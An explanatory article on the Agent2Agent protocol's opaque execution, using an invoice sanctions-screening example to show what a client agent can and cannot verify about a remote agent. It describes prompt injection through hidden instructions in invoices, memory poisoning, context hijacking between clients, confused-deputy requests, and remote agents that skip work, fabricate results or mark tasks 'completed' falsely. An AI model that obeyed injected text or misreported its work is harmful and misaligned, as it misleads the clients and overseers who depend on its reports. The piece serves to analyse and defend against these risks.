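# Opaque Remote Agents: What Isolation Protects and What a Client Cannot Verify

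## What a client sees when it delegates a task over Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for AI agents to find one another, delegate tasks and return results. The two agents often belong to different companies. The agent that sends a task is the client agent, or client, and the one that accepts it is the remote agent. The client receives an answer, but the protocol does not show it the model, memory, tools or reasoning behind that answer.

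An AI agent is software built around a language model. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, sets a goal. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent splits that goal into steps and carries them out without waiting for a human to approve each one. A language model only produces text, so the agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, the surrounding software runs the function, and the result goes back into the model's input. Delegation goes further than a tool call because the agent hands all or part of a goal to another agent, which chooses the steps itself.

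### History and adoption

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 partner companies. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2025), Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues expected a production-ready version before the end of that year, but the first stable specification, version 1.0, came out on March 12, 2026. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) recounts that Google donated the project in June 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, and that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Google gave neutral governance as one reason for the donation. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). That foundation, which works under the Linux Foundation, also houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard agents use to call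 tools and data sources.

A2A adoption figures depend on whether they count supporters or users. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations, up from more than 50 a year earlier. They include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce, but an organisation can support a standard without running any agents on it. According to a caption in Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol in November 2026. This figure measures use, but 22 firms are too few to represent an industry.

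API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) took a third approach and looked for the agent cards that A2A agents publish to describe themselves. In August 2026, 65 organisations published one, but a conforming client could read only ten of those cards. The count misses agents whose operators give their cards directly to known partners, which the protocol allows. All of these figures could be right if most of the backing has not yet led to agents that a stranger can find and use.

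### One task, from card to artifact

Suppose an importer's purchasing agent must check 200 invoices for suppliers on a sanctions list, a government's list of people and companies with whom business is forbidden. It delegates the check to a compliance agent that another firm runs. The examples below are in JSON, a text format made of named fields. They use the names from version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and leave out some required fields.

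The purchasing agent starts by fetching the compliance agent's card, usually from a fixed path on the compliance firm's web domain.

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Compliance Agent",
  "description": "Screens supplier invoices for sanctions risk.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Compliance Ltd" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "(address of the agent)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
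      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "sanctions-screening",
      "name": "Sanctions screening",
      "description": "Flags suppliers that appear on a sanctions list.",
      "tags": ["sanctions", "invoices"] }
  ]
}
```

The "capabilities" field covers connection features, such as whether the agent can stream updates, not how able the agent is. The "skills" field describes what the agent can do. The A2A specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and the compliance firm writes the description itself. The full card also states how a client must log in, for example with an API key or an OAuth token.

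The purchasing agent then logs in and sends a message. A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Flag every supplier on these 200 invoices that is on a sanctions list." },
      { "url": "(link to the file)",
        "filename": "invoices.zip",
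        "mediaType": "application/zip" }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

The last line matters for long jobs because without it, the call stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare notes that this default surprises almost everyone who builds a first client. The remote agent may answer a simple request with a single message, without creating a task, A2A's unit of work. For 200 invoices, it would more likely create a task and return its identifier.

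From then on the client follows the task through its states. A task begins as submitted and moves to working. It can pause in two ways: the remote agent needs more input, or it needs further credentials. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and after that the remote agent accepts no more messages about it. The client can ask for the current state at intervals, keep a stream open, or register an address to which the remote agent posts updates. Here the compliance agent has paused to ask a question:

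```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-381",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "parts": [ { "text": "Which lists apply: EU, US or both?" } ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The purchasing agent replies under the same task identifier, and the work continues. It could also ask the compliance agent to cancel the task, though the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation succeeds. When the work ends, the output arrives as an artifact attached to the task.

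```json
{
  "id": "task-381",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    { "artifactId": "result-1",
      "name": "Screening result",
      "parts": [
        { "data": {
            "invoicesChecked": 200,
            "flagged": [
              { "invoice": "INV-0147", "supplier": "Example Shipping Co" }
            ] } }
      ] }
  ]
}
```

A2A defines the structure that carries this answer but not the answer's content. The compliance agent added the "invoicesChecked" field, which is not part of A2A, and set its value to 200. The completed state is also the remote agent's own report that it finished successfully.

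### What crosses the boundary

The agent card has no field for which language model read the importer's invoices or which copy of the sanctions list the agent consulted. In version 1.0, the card has fourteen fields: the agent's name, description, version, provider, icon and documentation link, its addresses, its connection features, two fields on login, two on input and output formats, the skills, and optional digital signatures over the card. None of them is for identifying a model or a tool. The provider field is optional, so a valid card can omit the organisation that provides the agent. The operator chooses the version string, and no rule in the card's definition ties it to the model, so an operator could swap the model and leave "2.3.0" in place.

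After login, a client may be able to fetch an extended card with more detail, which can include extra skills. This card has the same structure, so it also has no field for the model. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a shorter card with only the name, description, addresses, version and skills.

The task object is just as sparse. The table sets out what the importer's agent receives about each part of the compliance agent's work.

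| Part of the remote agent's work | Standard field in A2A | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Nothing, unless the operator mentions it in a description |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | None | Nothing |
| Memory | None | An identifier that groups related tasks, without the stored content |
| Tools and data sources | None | Descriptions of skills, which state what the agent offers and not how it works |
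| Intermediate steps | Optional status messages | Whatever progress text the remote agent sends |
| Further agents that did part of the work | None | Nothing |

A task's "history" field holds messages that the client and the remote agent exchanged, not a log of the agent's work. If the compliance agent looked up 60 company names and got an error on four of them, the history would include the lookups and errors only if the agent wrote a message about them. Even those messages may be missing, because the remote agent decides which ones to keep and a client that loses its connection may never receive some of the updates. The A2A specification therefore bars developers from relying on messages to deliver critical information.

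An operator can choose to tell clients more. Messages, tasks and artifacts all have an open metadata field, and A2A lets an agent declare optional additions, called extensions, in its card. The compliance firm could define an extension that returns the date of the sanctions list with every result. But it does not have to, so a client with no prior relationship with the firm cannot count on getting the date.

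Likewise, the compliance agent learns nothing from the protocol about the purchasing agent's model or tools, though it does receive the 200 invoices.

### Why the designers chose opaque execution

The A2A specification calls this separation "opaque execution" and lists it among its guiding principles. Agents work from what each one declares it can do and what they send each other, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations." The principle therefore makes disclosure optional.

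The designers' first reason was practical. Companies build agents with different models and software frameworks, and before A2A a developer connecting two such agents had to write custom code for that pair, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). A protocol that required agents to expose their plans or memory would need every framework to agree on a format for them. A2A requires them to agree only on cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. The compliance firm can therefore rebuild its agent from scratch, and the importer's software will still work as long as the interface stays the same.

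The second reason is that an agent is meant to be more than a tool. Surapaneni and colleagues wanted agents to collaborate without being reduced to tools, even when they "don't share memory, tools and context". Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, published on the protocol's first anniversary, contrasts agents with ordinary programming interfaces, which it describes as rigid. In the invoice example, the compliance agent may need an hour, may have to ask which lists apply, and may have to decide whether two spellings of a name refer to one company. The importer wants to hand over those decisions along with the problem.

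This is a good argument for delegating whole goals, but a weaker one for hiding the work. An agent could accept an open-ended goal, work out the details itself and still return a list of the steps it took. Withholding those steps needs another justification, usually that separation protects each side's secrets and limits some kinds of damage.

### How MCP differs

MCP, which Anthropic introduced, puts the choice of steps on the caller's side. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MCP*, describes the pattern: an application asks a remote system which operations it offers, invokes one of them and gets a structured answer. The system that offers the operations is an MCP server. For each one it supplies a name, a description and an input schema, which states the values that the function accepts. A compliance firm that offered its sanctions data over MCP might publish this:

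```json
{
  "name": "search_sanctions_list",
  "description": "Looks up one company name on one sanctions list.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "company": { "type": "string" },
      "list": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EU", "US"] }
    },
    "required": ["company", "list"]
  }
}
```

Now the purchasing agent has to do the screening itself. If the 200 invoices come from 60 suppliers, it makes 120 calls, one for each supplier on each of the two lists. The importer can record the name searched and the answer for every call. If the agent skips a supplier, the calls for that supplier are missing from the record. Over A2A, the importer has only one request, perhaps a question and an answer, and one artifact reporting that 200 invoices were checked.

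The code of an MCP server can be as hidden from the client as the inside of an A2A agent. When another company runs the server, the importer cannot tell whether `search_sanctions_list` searches today's list or last year's, or whether a language model inside the function guesses at near matches, because the input schema describes only what the function accepts. Ghumare comes close to concluding that MCP is transparent and A2A opaque when he explains that an A2A client gets none of the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, and calls that "the whole difference from MCP".

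The MCP caller does control the sequence of calls. It picks each function, sets each input, reads each answer before making the next call, and can stop at any point. How useful this control is depends on how finely the server divides the work. If the compliance firm had published a single function, `screen_invoices`, that took the whole batch and returned a list of flags, the importer would see hardly more than it does over A2A.

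But to use the fine-grained function well, the purchasing agent must know how to screen suppliers, including which lists matter, how to handle a name transliterated from Russian or Arabic, and when a partial match deserves a second look. An importer probably goes to a specialist firm because its own agent is bad at this.

Many systems use both protocols. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* recommends that agents communicate with each other over A2A and that each one use MCP internally to reach its own tools. The compliance agent in the example would then make the same 120 calls to a sanctions database, with the same named functions and inputs, and someone could check them for gaps in the same way. But the compliance firm would hold the record of those calls, and A2A doesn't require the firm to share it.

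## What keeping agents' internals separate protects

The compliance firm keeps the record of its database calls on its own side, along with the database password, the system prompt and its other clients' files. The security case for opaque execution is that an importer's agent cannot leak or misuse what it never receives.

### Credentials and tools

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in one of the 200 invoices. When the purchasing agent reads the invoice, its language model may follow the hidden instruction as if the importer had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. If the purchasing agent held the password to the sanctions database, the attacker could instruct it to copy the database or send them the password.

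Over A2A, the purchasing agent holds only its own login for the compliance agent, and the agent card doesn't give addresses for the tools behind the compliance agent. The attacker can still make the purchasing agent order useless screenings or upload the wrong files, but every such request must go through the compliance agent. Once the compliance firm notices, it can revoke that client's login without changing the database password.

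Eon, which runs a cloud data platform, split up its assistant partly for this reason. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes the assistant, Buzz, as a router that passes each question to a specialist agent. About twenty specialists run inside the same service as Buzz. Eon moved its triage agent out of that service because the agent has "production credentials Buzz has no business holding", meaning logins to live systems. Buzz draws its answers from support desks and call transcripts, among other sources, so it reads text from outsiders. An instruction hidden in a support ticket could reach Buzz, but Buzz would not have those logins to give away.

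Eon also separated its agents because they change at different times. The triage agent follows the release schedule of the company's backend software, while Eon updates another agent whenever its definitions of tables and metrics change. Eon also wanted customers to be able to plug in agents they had built, whose source code Eon would never see. The company reports no attack that the separation stopped, and it says a custom web interface would have worked for its own two agents. So the protection comes from keeping credentials in a separate service. A2A is one way to reach such a service, but a remote MCP server would hide its database password from the caller equally well.

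This separation lets the operator keep control of its tools and leaves the client with fewer secrets for an attacker to take. The importer also keeps its own logins to itself unless the compliance agent pauses the task to ask for one. In that case, Ghumare advises sending the credential over a separate channel, because every agent that relays a message can read any credential in it.

### The operator's own rules

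Since clients can reach the tools only through the remote agent, the operator can check each request before any tool runs. The compliance firm could cap the number of searches per day, or have an employee approve any search on a named person. If it gave importers the database password instead, it would have to build those rules into the database or trust every importer to follow them.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a remote agent, at a minimum, to reject requests without valid credentials and to return an authorization error when a logged-in client lacks permission. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, adds that section 13.1 of the specification requires authorization checks on every operation. A client that asks for a list of tasks gets only the ones it is allowed to see.

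The remote agent must also check access before it looks up a task, so that its error message does not reveal whether the task exists. If it returned "forbidden" for a real task and "not found" for an invented one, a client could learn which tasks were real by trying different identifiers. Ghumare points out that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task.

These checks benefit the operator most. They also benefit the client when they keep its files from other clients, but the client cannot see the operator's rules or confirm that the agent applied them.

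### Memory

Many agents keep a memory between conversations. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on memory poisoning, describes a common design in which the agent writes one or more entries to a database after most interactions. When a new question arrives, the software converts it to a vector, which is a list of numbers, and finds the stored entries whose vectors are closest to it by cosine similarity. It puts those entries into the model's input ahead of the question, where they serve as facts or as examples to follow. An attacker who plants a false entry, such as "Legal has cleared Example Shipping Co", can therefore change answers that the agent gives weeks later.

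When many users share a memory store, one user's false entry can affect everyone who uses it later. *SMSR* cites an earlier attack, MINJA, that injected entries into shared memory in about 98% of attempts with GPT-4 and Claude. That rate measures successful injections, not how often the entries changed a later answer. A2A does not require agents to share a store, so a false entry in the purchasing agent's memory does not automatically appear in the compliance agent's.

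The evidence that poisoning works is stronger than the evidence that separation contains it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) presents 155 test scenarios in four domains. Each runs over several sessions, so that a malicious instruction can enter memory in one session and influence the agent in a later one. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though the effects on later behaviour differed a lot between systems. But the study compared memory designs, and neither it nor the MINJA figure compares the same agents with a shared store and with separate ones. These results therefore don't show how much separation reduces the spread of false entries.

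Separate stores also leave other routes for contamination open. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists messages between agents and data passed through tools among these routes. It describes a simulation with populations of up to one million agents, in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, spread through conversations between randomly paired agents. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing separation, researchers used system prompts to give agents harmful goals that they could store for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the dedicated memory interface, some agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

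In the invoice example, the purchasing agent could write its false entry into a message. The compliance agent would read it as a claim from a client and might reject it or save it to its own memory. Separation removes the direct route into that memory and gives the receiving operator a chance to filter incoming messages.

Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes a deployment whose engineers compared three memory designs on paper, without measurements. They saw a risk that a shared store would expose data across agents. Giving each agent a separate store avoided that risk, but they dismissed this design early because every agent would need its own database and the agents' versions of a conversation could become inconsistent. They chose to keep the conversation history with a coordinating agent, which sends each specialist only the parts it needs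 and condenses the history every ten turns.

Specialists in this design keep no conversation history that anyone could poison. But a false entry in the coordinator's history can still reach all of them, and the summaries can lose details or add errors.

Separate memory protects both companies by keeping one's poisoned entries out of the other's store. It does less for clients who share a remote agent, because they all depend on whatever memory that agent keeps.

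### Prompts, methods and other people's data

The compliance firm's method for matching transliterated names may be its main product, and its system prompt may describe that method in detail. Over A2A, the firm can sell the results without revealing the method. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* includes this among the protocol's privacy benefits.

The firm may also hold other parties' data, such as a commercial watchlist it is not licensed to share or the screening histories of competing importers. A protocol that required agents to share their memory would expose this data with every task.

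Opacity spares the operator from sending such material, but an agent's answers can still give it away. The survey on memory security describes two attacks that work from outside. ADAM uses the agent's responses to estimate what its private memory contains, then adapts its next questions to that estimate. MRM-MIA can test whether a particular record is in a chat agent's memory from the agent's outputs alone. A competitor might use such a test to find out whether the importer had asked about a certain supplier. Keeping the memory private makes its contents harder to obtain, because an attacker has to infer them instead of reading them.

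The remote operator and the third parties whose data it holds gain the most from this separation. The importer gets the same protection for its own prompt, which might state the highest price its purchasing agent may accept, but it cannot examine the method it is paying for.

### The confused deputy problem

A client without the remote agent's password can still ask the agent to use it. Suppose the compliance agent's database account can read every client's screening history. A rival importer with a valid login sends a batch of invoices with an instruction to first list the suppliers the agent has flagged for other firms in the trade. If the model complies, it runs the query under its own account, and the database allows it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority.

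Free text makes the problem worse because an A2A message can contain any request, and the remote agent's model interprets it. The designers wanted remote agents to have this freedom, but an attacker can exploit it. By contrast, the MCP function `search_sanctions_list` accepts a company name and one of two lists, so a caller has no way to ask it for other clients' histories.

Eon had to deal with the same weakness in ordinary use. Its customers' definitions depend on who is asking. For example, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions. If Buzz passes on a question without naming the person who asked it, the remote agent answers as a service identity, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. The answer may then use the wrong definition, or data the person has no right to see.

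Eon's solution was to put the user and the session into A2A's context identifier. The remote agent reads them and queries the data catalogue with that user's access token. With that token, the agent can fetch only what the user's role allows, even if someone has manipulated the model into requesting more.

This works for Eon because it runs both agents. A2A has no standard field for the person who is asking, so an outside client would not know Eon's convention. A user name in an identifier is also unverified, and a compromised client could change it. The token has to provide the protection, and the remote agent must not issue or look one up based on the name alone. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, suggests carrying the original requester's identity and permissions along the chain in a short-lived signed token. AuthZed sells authorization software, and its *Agent-to-agent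 (A2A) communication* warns that giving agents broad permissions risks data leaks.

An operator might instead write "never discuss other clients" into the system prompt and keep the prompt secret. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to find wording that gets around the rule. But the rule still depends on the model obeying it, unlike a database permission, so the compliance firm needs to restrict the agent's account even if no outsider ever reads the prompt.

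The opaque interface also doesn't limit what the remote agent can do. A sandbox would restrict the agent to approved files and addresses, but the operator has to build one. Without a sandbox, a hijacked compliance agent could send all 200 invoices to a stranger and still return a normal-looking artifact to the importer.

### One client's context in another client's answer

Clients of the same remote agent also need protection from each other, and the A2A specification leaves a gap here. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, searched the specification for attacks that a client or agent could carry out while following every rule. One of the two findings they consider most severe concerns the context identifier, such as the "ctx-12" that groups the importer's tasks. A remote agent may use it to look up the earlier conversation, and the specification encourages agents to draw on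 that conversation in their answers. A client can start a new task in an existing context by sending the identifier without a task identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-900",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Which suppliers have we discussed so far?" }
    ]
  }
}
```

According to Lotfi and colleagues, a task belongs to the client that created it, but no client owns a context. If a rival importer sent this message under its own valid login, the compliance agent could create a task for the rival and answer from the first importer's history, revealing which suppliers the first importer is considering. The rival's messages would also become part of that history, so a line such as "Legal has cleared Example Shipping Co" could influence the next answer the first importer receives.

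The first importer would have trouble noticing. It can ask for all tasks under ctx-12, but the remote agent must return only the tasks the importer is allowed to see. This privacy rule would probably hide the rival's task.

The same mix-up could happen without an attacker. Agents may accept identifiers that clients make up, and two importers might both choose "invoices-october". If the compliance agent filed both conversations under that name, each importer could get answers based partly on the other's data, without receiving an error message.

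To attack deliberately, the rival must know the identifier. A long random identifier is hard to guess, though it could leak through a log. An identifier built from an application name, a user name and a session, as at Eon, is easier to guess if the session part is predictable. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes a setup in which each broker (an agent that routes requests to others) generates its own identifiers for the requests it receives. This makes accidental clashes unlikely, but a client that obtains an identifier could still try to use it.

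Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification and did not attack running agents, so they show that a compliant agent can have this flaw, but not how many do. They read the mandatory checks in section 13.1 as covering only operations on tasks, while AGNTCY reads the section as requiring a check on every operation. Under AGNTCY's reading, a remote agent would also have to check the rival's message. To do that, it would need to know whose context ctx-12 is, which the specification does not require it to record.

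Lotfi and colleagues propose that the remote agent tie each context to the client that created it. If anyone else sends a message with that context's identifier, the agent must return an authorization error and leave the stored conversation unchanged. Clients could still share a context with the owner's permission. The researchers checked the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for cases that break a stated rule. With only A2A's existing protections in the model, Alloy found a case in which one client entered another's context. It no longer found this violation after they added the ownership rule. They have not yet assessed whether the change would break compatibility with A2A's official software libraries.

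They reported the problem and the proposed fix to the A2A project. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they do not say whether it has accepted the ownership rule.

The compliance firm can act before the committee does. The specification already lets an agent refuse an identifier that a client supplies, so the firm can store the creator's identity with each context and refuse access to anyone else. It could also keep no conversation history, as in Microsoft's design, and have each client send the relevant background with its request. A stolen identifier would then expose no history, but clients would have to send the firm more information each time.

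The clients gain most from either measure, but only the operator can implement it. An importer with two separate accounts could run a limited test by starting a context under one and trying to enter it from the other. If that works, the importer has found the flaw, unless the firm deliberately lets a company's accounts share contexts.

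## What a client cannot learn from the protocol

The importer's test with two accounts could expose one flaw on the compliance firm's side, but most of what the importer would like to know about the agent is harder to find out. Economists study this difficulty as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to someone who knows more about it and may want something different. Here the importer is the principal, and the compliance agent and the firm that operates it are together the delegate.

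### Hidden information and hidden action

Hidden information is what the delegate knows about itself before the task begins that the client doesn't know. The compliance firm knows which model it runs, how old its sanctions list is and perhaps how many matches its agent missed last year. Clients who can't tell good delegates from bad ones tend to end up with bad ones, a problem economists call adverse selection.

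Hidden action is what the delegate does during the task, out of the client's sight. The compliance agent might look up all 60 suppliers or only 40, and it might retry the four lookups that returned errors or ignore them. Economists call this moral hazard. The firm saves money by doing less, while the importer bears most of the loss if a sanctioned supplier gets through.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply both terms to systems in which one language-model agent supervises others. They argue that the supervisor misses a lot, because each agent reads material that never enters the supervisor's input, a model's parameters are very hard to interpret, and an agent's explanation of a decision is usually a reconstruction after the fact. Their main case is a model that secretly pursues goals of its own. In the invoice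 example, the firm's wish to save on computing costs is reason enough to take shortcuts, even if the model has no secret goals. The importer could not tell a shortcut from an honest mistake by the agent.

Hidden information can damage a whole market. Rauba and colleagues retell the standard example of used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car offer the price of an average one, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. If importers can't recognise a careful compliance agent, careful firms may likewise be unable to recover their higher costs. This is a prediction from theory, not an observation of the market for A2A agents.

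Sellers can respond with signals. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists credentials, warranties and performance histories. A signal works when it is a greater burden for a bad delegate than for a good one. For example, a careless firm that promised to pay for every missed match would have to pay more often than a careful one. The skill description in an agent card doesn't work as a signal, because a false description takes no more effort to write than a true one.

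The classic remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find is enough to persuade the miner to work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

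But paying for results works only as well as the client can judge them. The mine owner can see the gold, while the importer may learn of a missed match only when a bank blocks a payment months later, or may never learn of it.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. In its setup, the delegate privately picks a language model and a token budget, the amount of text the model may process. Output quality rises with the budget but levels off. The client offers a linear contract, which in its usual form pays the delegate a fixed share α of the output's value. As α increases, it can cross a threshold at which the delegate switches to another language model.

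As an invented example, suppose a cheap model costs the firm €5 to run and produces a screening worth €80 to the importer, while a better model costs €10 and produces one worth €90. If the firm receives a share α of that value, it earns 80α − 5 with the cheap model and 90α − 10 with the better one, so it prefers the better model only when α is above 0.5. The importer would then keep about €45. If it gave the firm only one sixteenth, just enough to cover the cheap model's cost, it would keep €75, so it would settle for the cheap model. If it could see which model the firm used, it could pay €10 for the better one and keep €80.

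Charging by the token has problems too. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* cites earlier work by Bu and Ma, who found that token-based prices give delegates too little incentive for effort the client can't see. The two companies have to agree on their terms outside A2A, and Ghumare notes that even payment belongs to a separate protocol.

### Eight claims a client may want to rely on

The table lists eight claims about the compliance agent and what the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides for each. "Independent evidence" means evidence that does not depend only on the word of the agent or its operator.

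| Claim | What A2A provides | Who asserts it | What would count as independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | A web certificate for the domain and an optional signature on the card | The publisher, with a certificate authority vouching for the domain | A signature that matches a key the client obtained from a trusted source other than the card |
| Skill | A name, description, tags and optional example prompts | The operator | Test tasks with known answers, or an attestation from someone who ran such tests |
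| Model | No field | The operator, if anyone | A hardware-signed report of the code in use, or tests that tell models apart |
| Tools used | No field | The operator, if anyone | The tool provider's own record of the queries |
| Instructions followed | No field beyond the messages and the result | The remote agent | Planted cases whose right answer depends on the instruction |
| Sub-delegation | No field | The operator, if anyone | Signed statements from every agent that handled the task |
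| Data deletion | A recommendation that agents offer a way to request it | The operator | An auditor's inspection of the operator's storage and backups |
| Completion | The state "completed" | The remote agent | The client's own check of the artifact |

A2A involves an outside party only in verifying the publisher's identity. That party, a certificate authority, vouches for a web domain but not for a company's competence. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients check the certificate.

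Data deletion and sub-delegation are especially hard to verify because the importer wants proof that something is absent. An auditor who finds no copy of the invoices on the firm's servers has not ruled out a copy elsewhere. Even if two agents sign statements that they handled the task, a third could have handled it without signing. A client can use A2A's standard operations to delete the address where the agent posts updates, but not to delete a task or its files. The specification requires agents to comply with data protection law but defines no receipt that would show the importer that they complied.

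### What a signed card proves

To sign its card, the compliance firm first converts the JSON to a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the result. It then computes a signature over that text with its private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. A header that travels with the signature tells the client which key to use:

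```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "key-1",
  "jku": "(address of a set of public keys)"
}
```

If anyone changes the card after the firm signs it, the check fails. This stops what Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and replaces only the agent's address. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, lists other changes that a signature would expose, such as a dropped login requirement or an added skill.

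The check identifies the publisher only if the client trusts the key. An impostor can write a card in the compliance firm's name, sign it with its own key and put the address of that key in the "jku" field. A client that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid. The importer therefore needs to get the firm's public key some other way, for example when the two companies sign a contract.

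Even with the right key, a client can verify only that the firm signed the skill description, not that the description is true. If the firm signs a card that advertises screening against every EU list but its agent uses only one, the signature is still valid. Ghumare separates verifying the signature from the later decision about whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

Many clients may not get even this much assurance. The specification makes signing optional. In AG2, developers must turn on card signing and card verification separately, so an operator can sign its card without any client checking the signature. Google Cloud's shortened card has no signature field.

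### Why "completed" is a self-report

The remote agent marks the task as completed on its own, and the protocol has no step in which the client accepts or disputes this. If the purchasing agent notices that a supplier is missing from the result, it cannot reopen the task. It has to start a new one, where it can refer to the old task's identifier.

When the purchasing agent receives the completed state, it can stop waiting and read the artifact. But the compliance agent would send the same state after a thorough screening, after one that skipped 20 suppliers, or after no screening at all.

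### A systematic search for gaps in the specification

A2ABREAK, the study by Lotfi and colleagues that found the context flaw, analysed the whole version 1.0.0 specification in three stages to look for such gaps.

They first used a language model to turn the specification into 929 short formal statements. One pass extracted definitions, such as the possible states of a task, and a separate pass extracted rules, which the specification marks with words such as "must" and "should". The software then compared every statement with the original text, and people reviewed the results before the next stage.

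In the second stage, they built a finite-state machine, which lists every state an interaction can be in and every transition from one state to another. Only 283 of the statements described states or transitions. After the software merged duplicates, 37 states and 76 transitions remained.

In the third stage, a language model searched the map for attacks. The imagined attacker is a client, a remote agent or an intermediary that follows every rule and recommendation and switches on optional protections such as card signing. An operator therefore can't avoid the attacks it found just by following the specification more closely.

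Five runs of the search produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, removed one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack. That left 11 confirmed flaws:

| Stage of the interaction | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody vouches for skill claims; the rules on which signing keys to trust have a gap |
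| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's context |
| Carrying out the task | Updates can keep flowing after a client loses access; pieces of an artifact lack an integrity check; a task can change between a permission check and the action that follows; the address for updates can go unverified |
| Pausing for input or credentials | A request for credentials can widen an agent's permissions; the original requester's identity gets lost along a chain of agents; agents that delegate in a circle can wait for one another forever; a paused task has no time limit |

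Precision is the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. Excluding the duplicate, it was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. This measures how often A2ABREAK's automated stages were right, not how many A2A agents are vulnerable or how likely an attack is. With only 15 candidates, one different verdict would have changed the figure by almost seven percentage points. The reviewers were also judging the output of their own system.

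Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a search finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%, which is possible only if recall is measured against the candidates A2ABREAK produced. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so the study can't show how many A2ABREAK missed.

The map might be incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues ran the mapping stages on 14 other protocols for which experts had already drawn state machines. The software found 104 of the 108 states but only 210 of the 297 transitions, with a language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. If the software also missed transitions in A2A, it could have missed attacks that use them.

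Still, the map seems to have been worth building. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification and asked to find attacks, it produced nine candidates in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks.

Lotfi and colleagues did not test running agents. The compliance firm may have closed several of these gaps in its own software, or its software may have bugs that reading the specification would not reveal. Most of the 11 flaws concern access and reliability more than opacity, and would remain even if agents showed one another all their work. The flaw about skill claims bears most directly on hidden information.

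### Unattested skill claims

In this attack, a dishonest agent publishes a card that lists a "sanctions-screening" skill the agent does not have. The importer's purchasing agent finds the card, picks the dishonest agent because of the description, logs in and sends it the 200 invoices. The dishonest agent copies them, invents a list of flagged suppliers and marks the task as completed. No step causes a protocol error. The purchasing agent may then pass the invented list to a payments agent.

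A2A clients cannot verify an agent's skill descriptions, yet they use them to decide where to send confidential files. One could argue that this is a missing feature rather than a flaw, because A2A openly calls skills descriptive and a dishonest company can also lie on its website. Lotfi and colleagues did not include it among the two findings they reported to the project as most severe.

Their proposed fix is third-party skill attestation, in which an outside party signs a statement about a particular skill. In the invoice example, the signed content might look like this:

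```json
{
  "skill": "sanctions-screening",
  "agent": "Invoice Compliance Agent",
  "agentKey": "key-1",
  "validUntil": "2027-03-31",
  "attester": "Example Audit Ltd"
}
```

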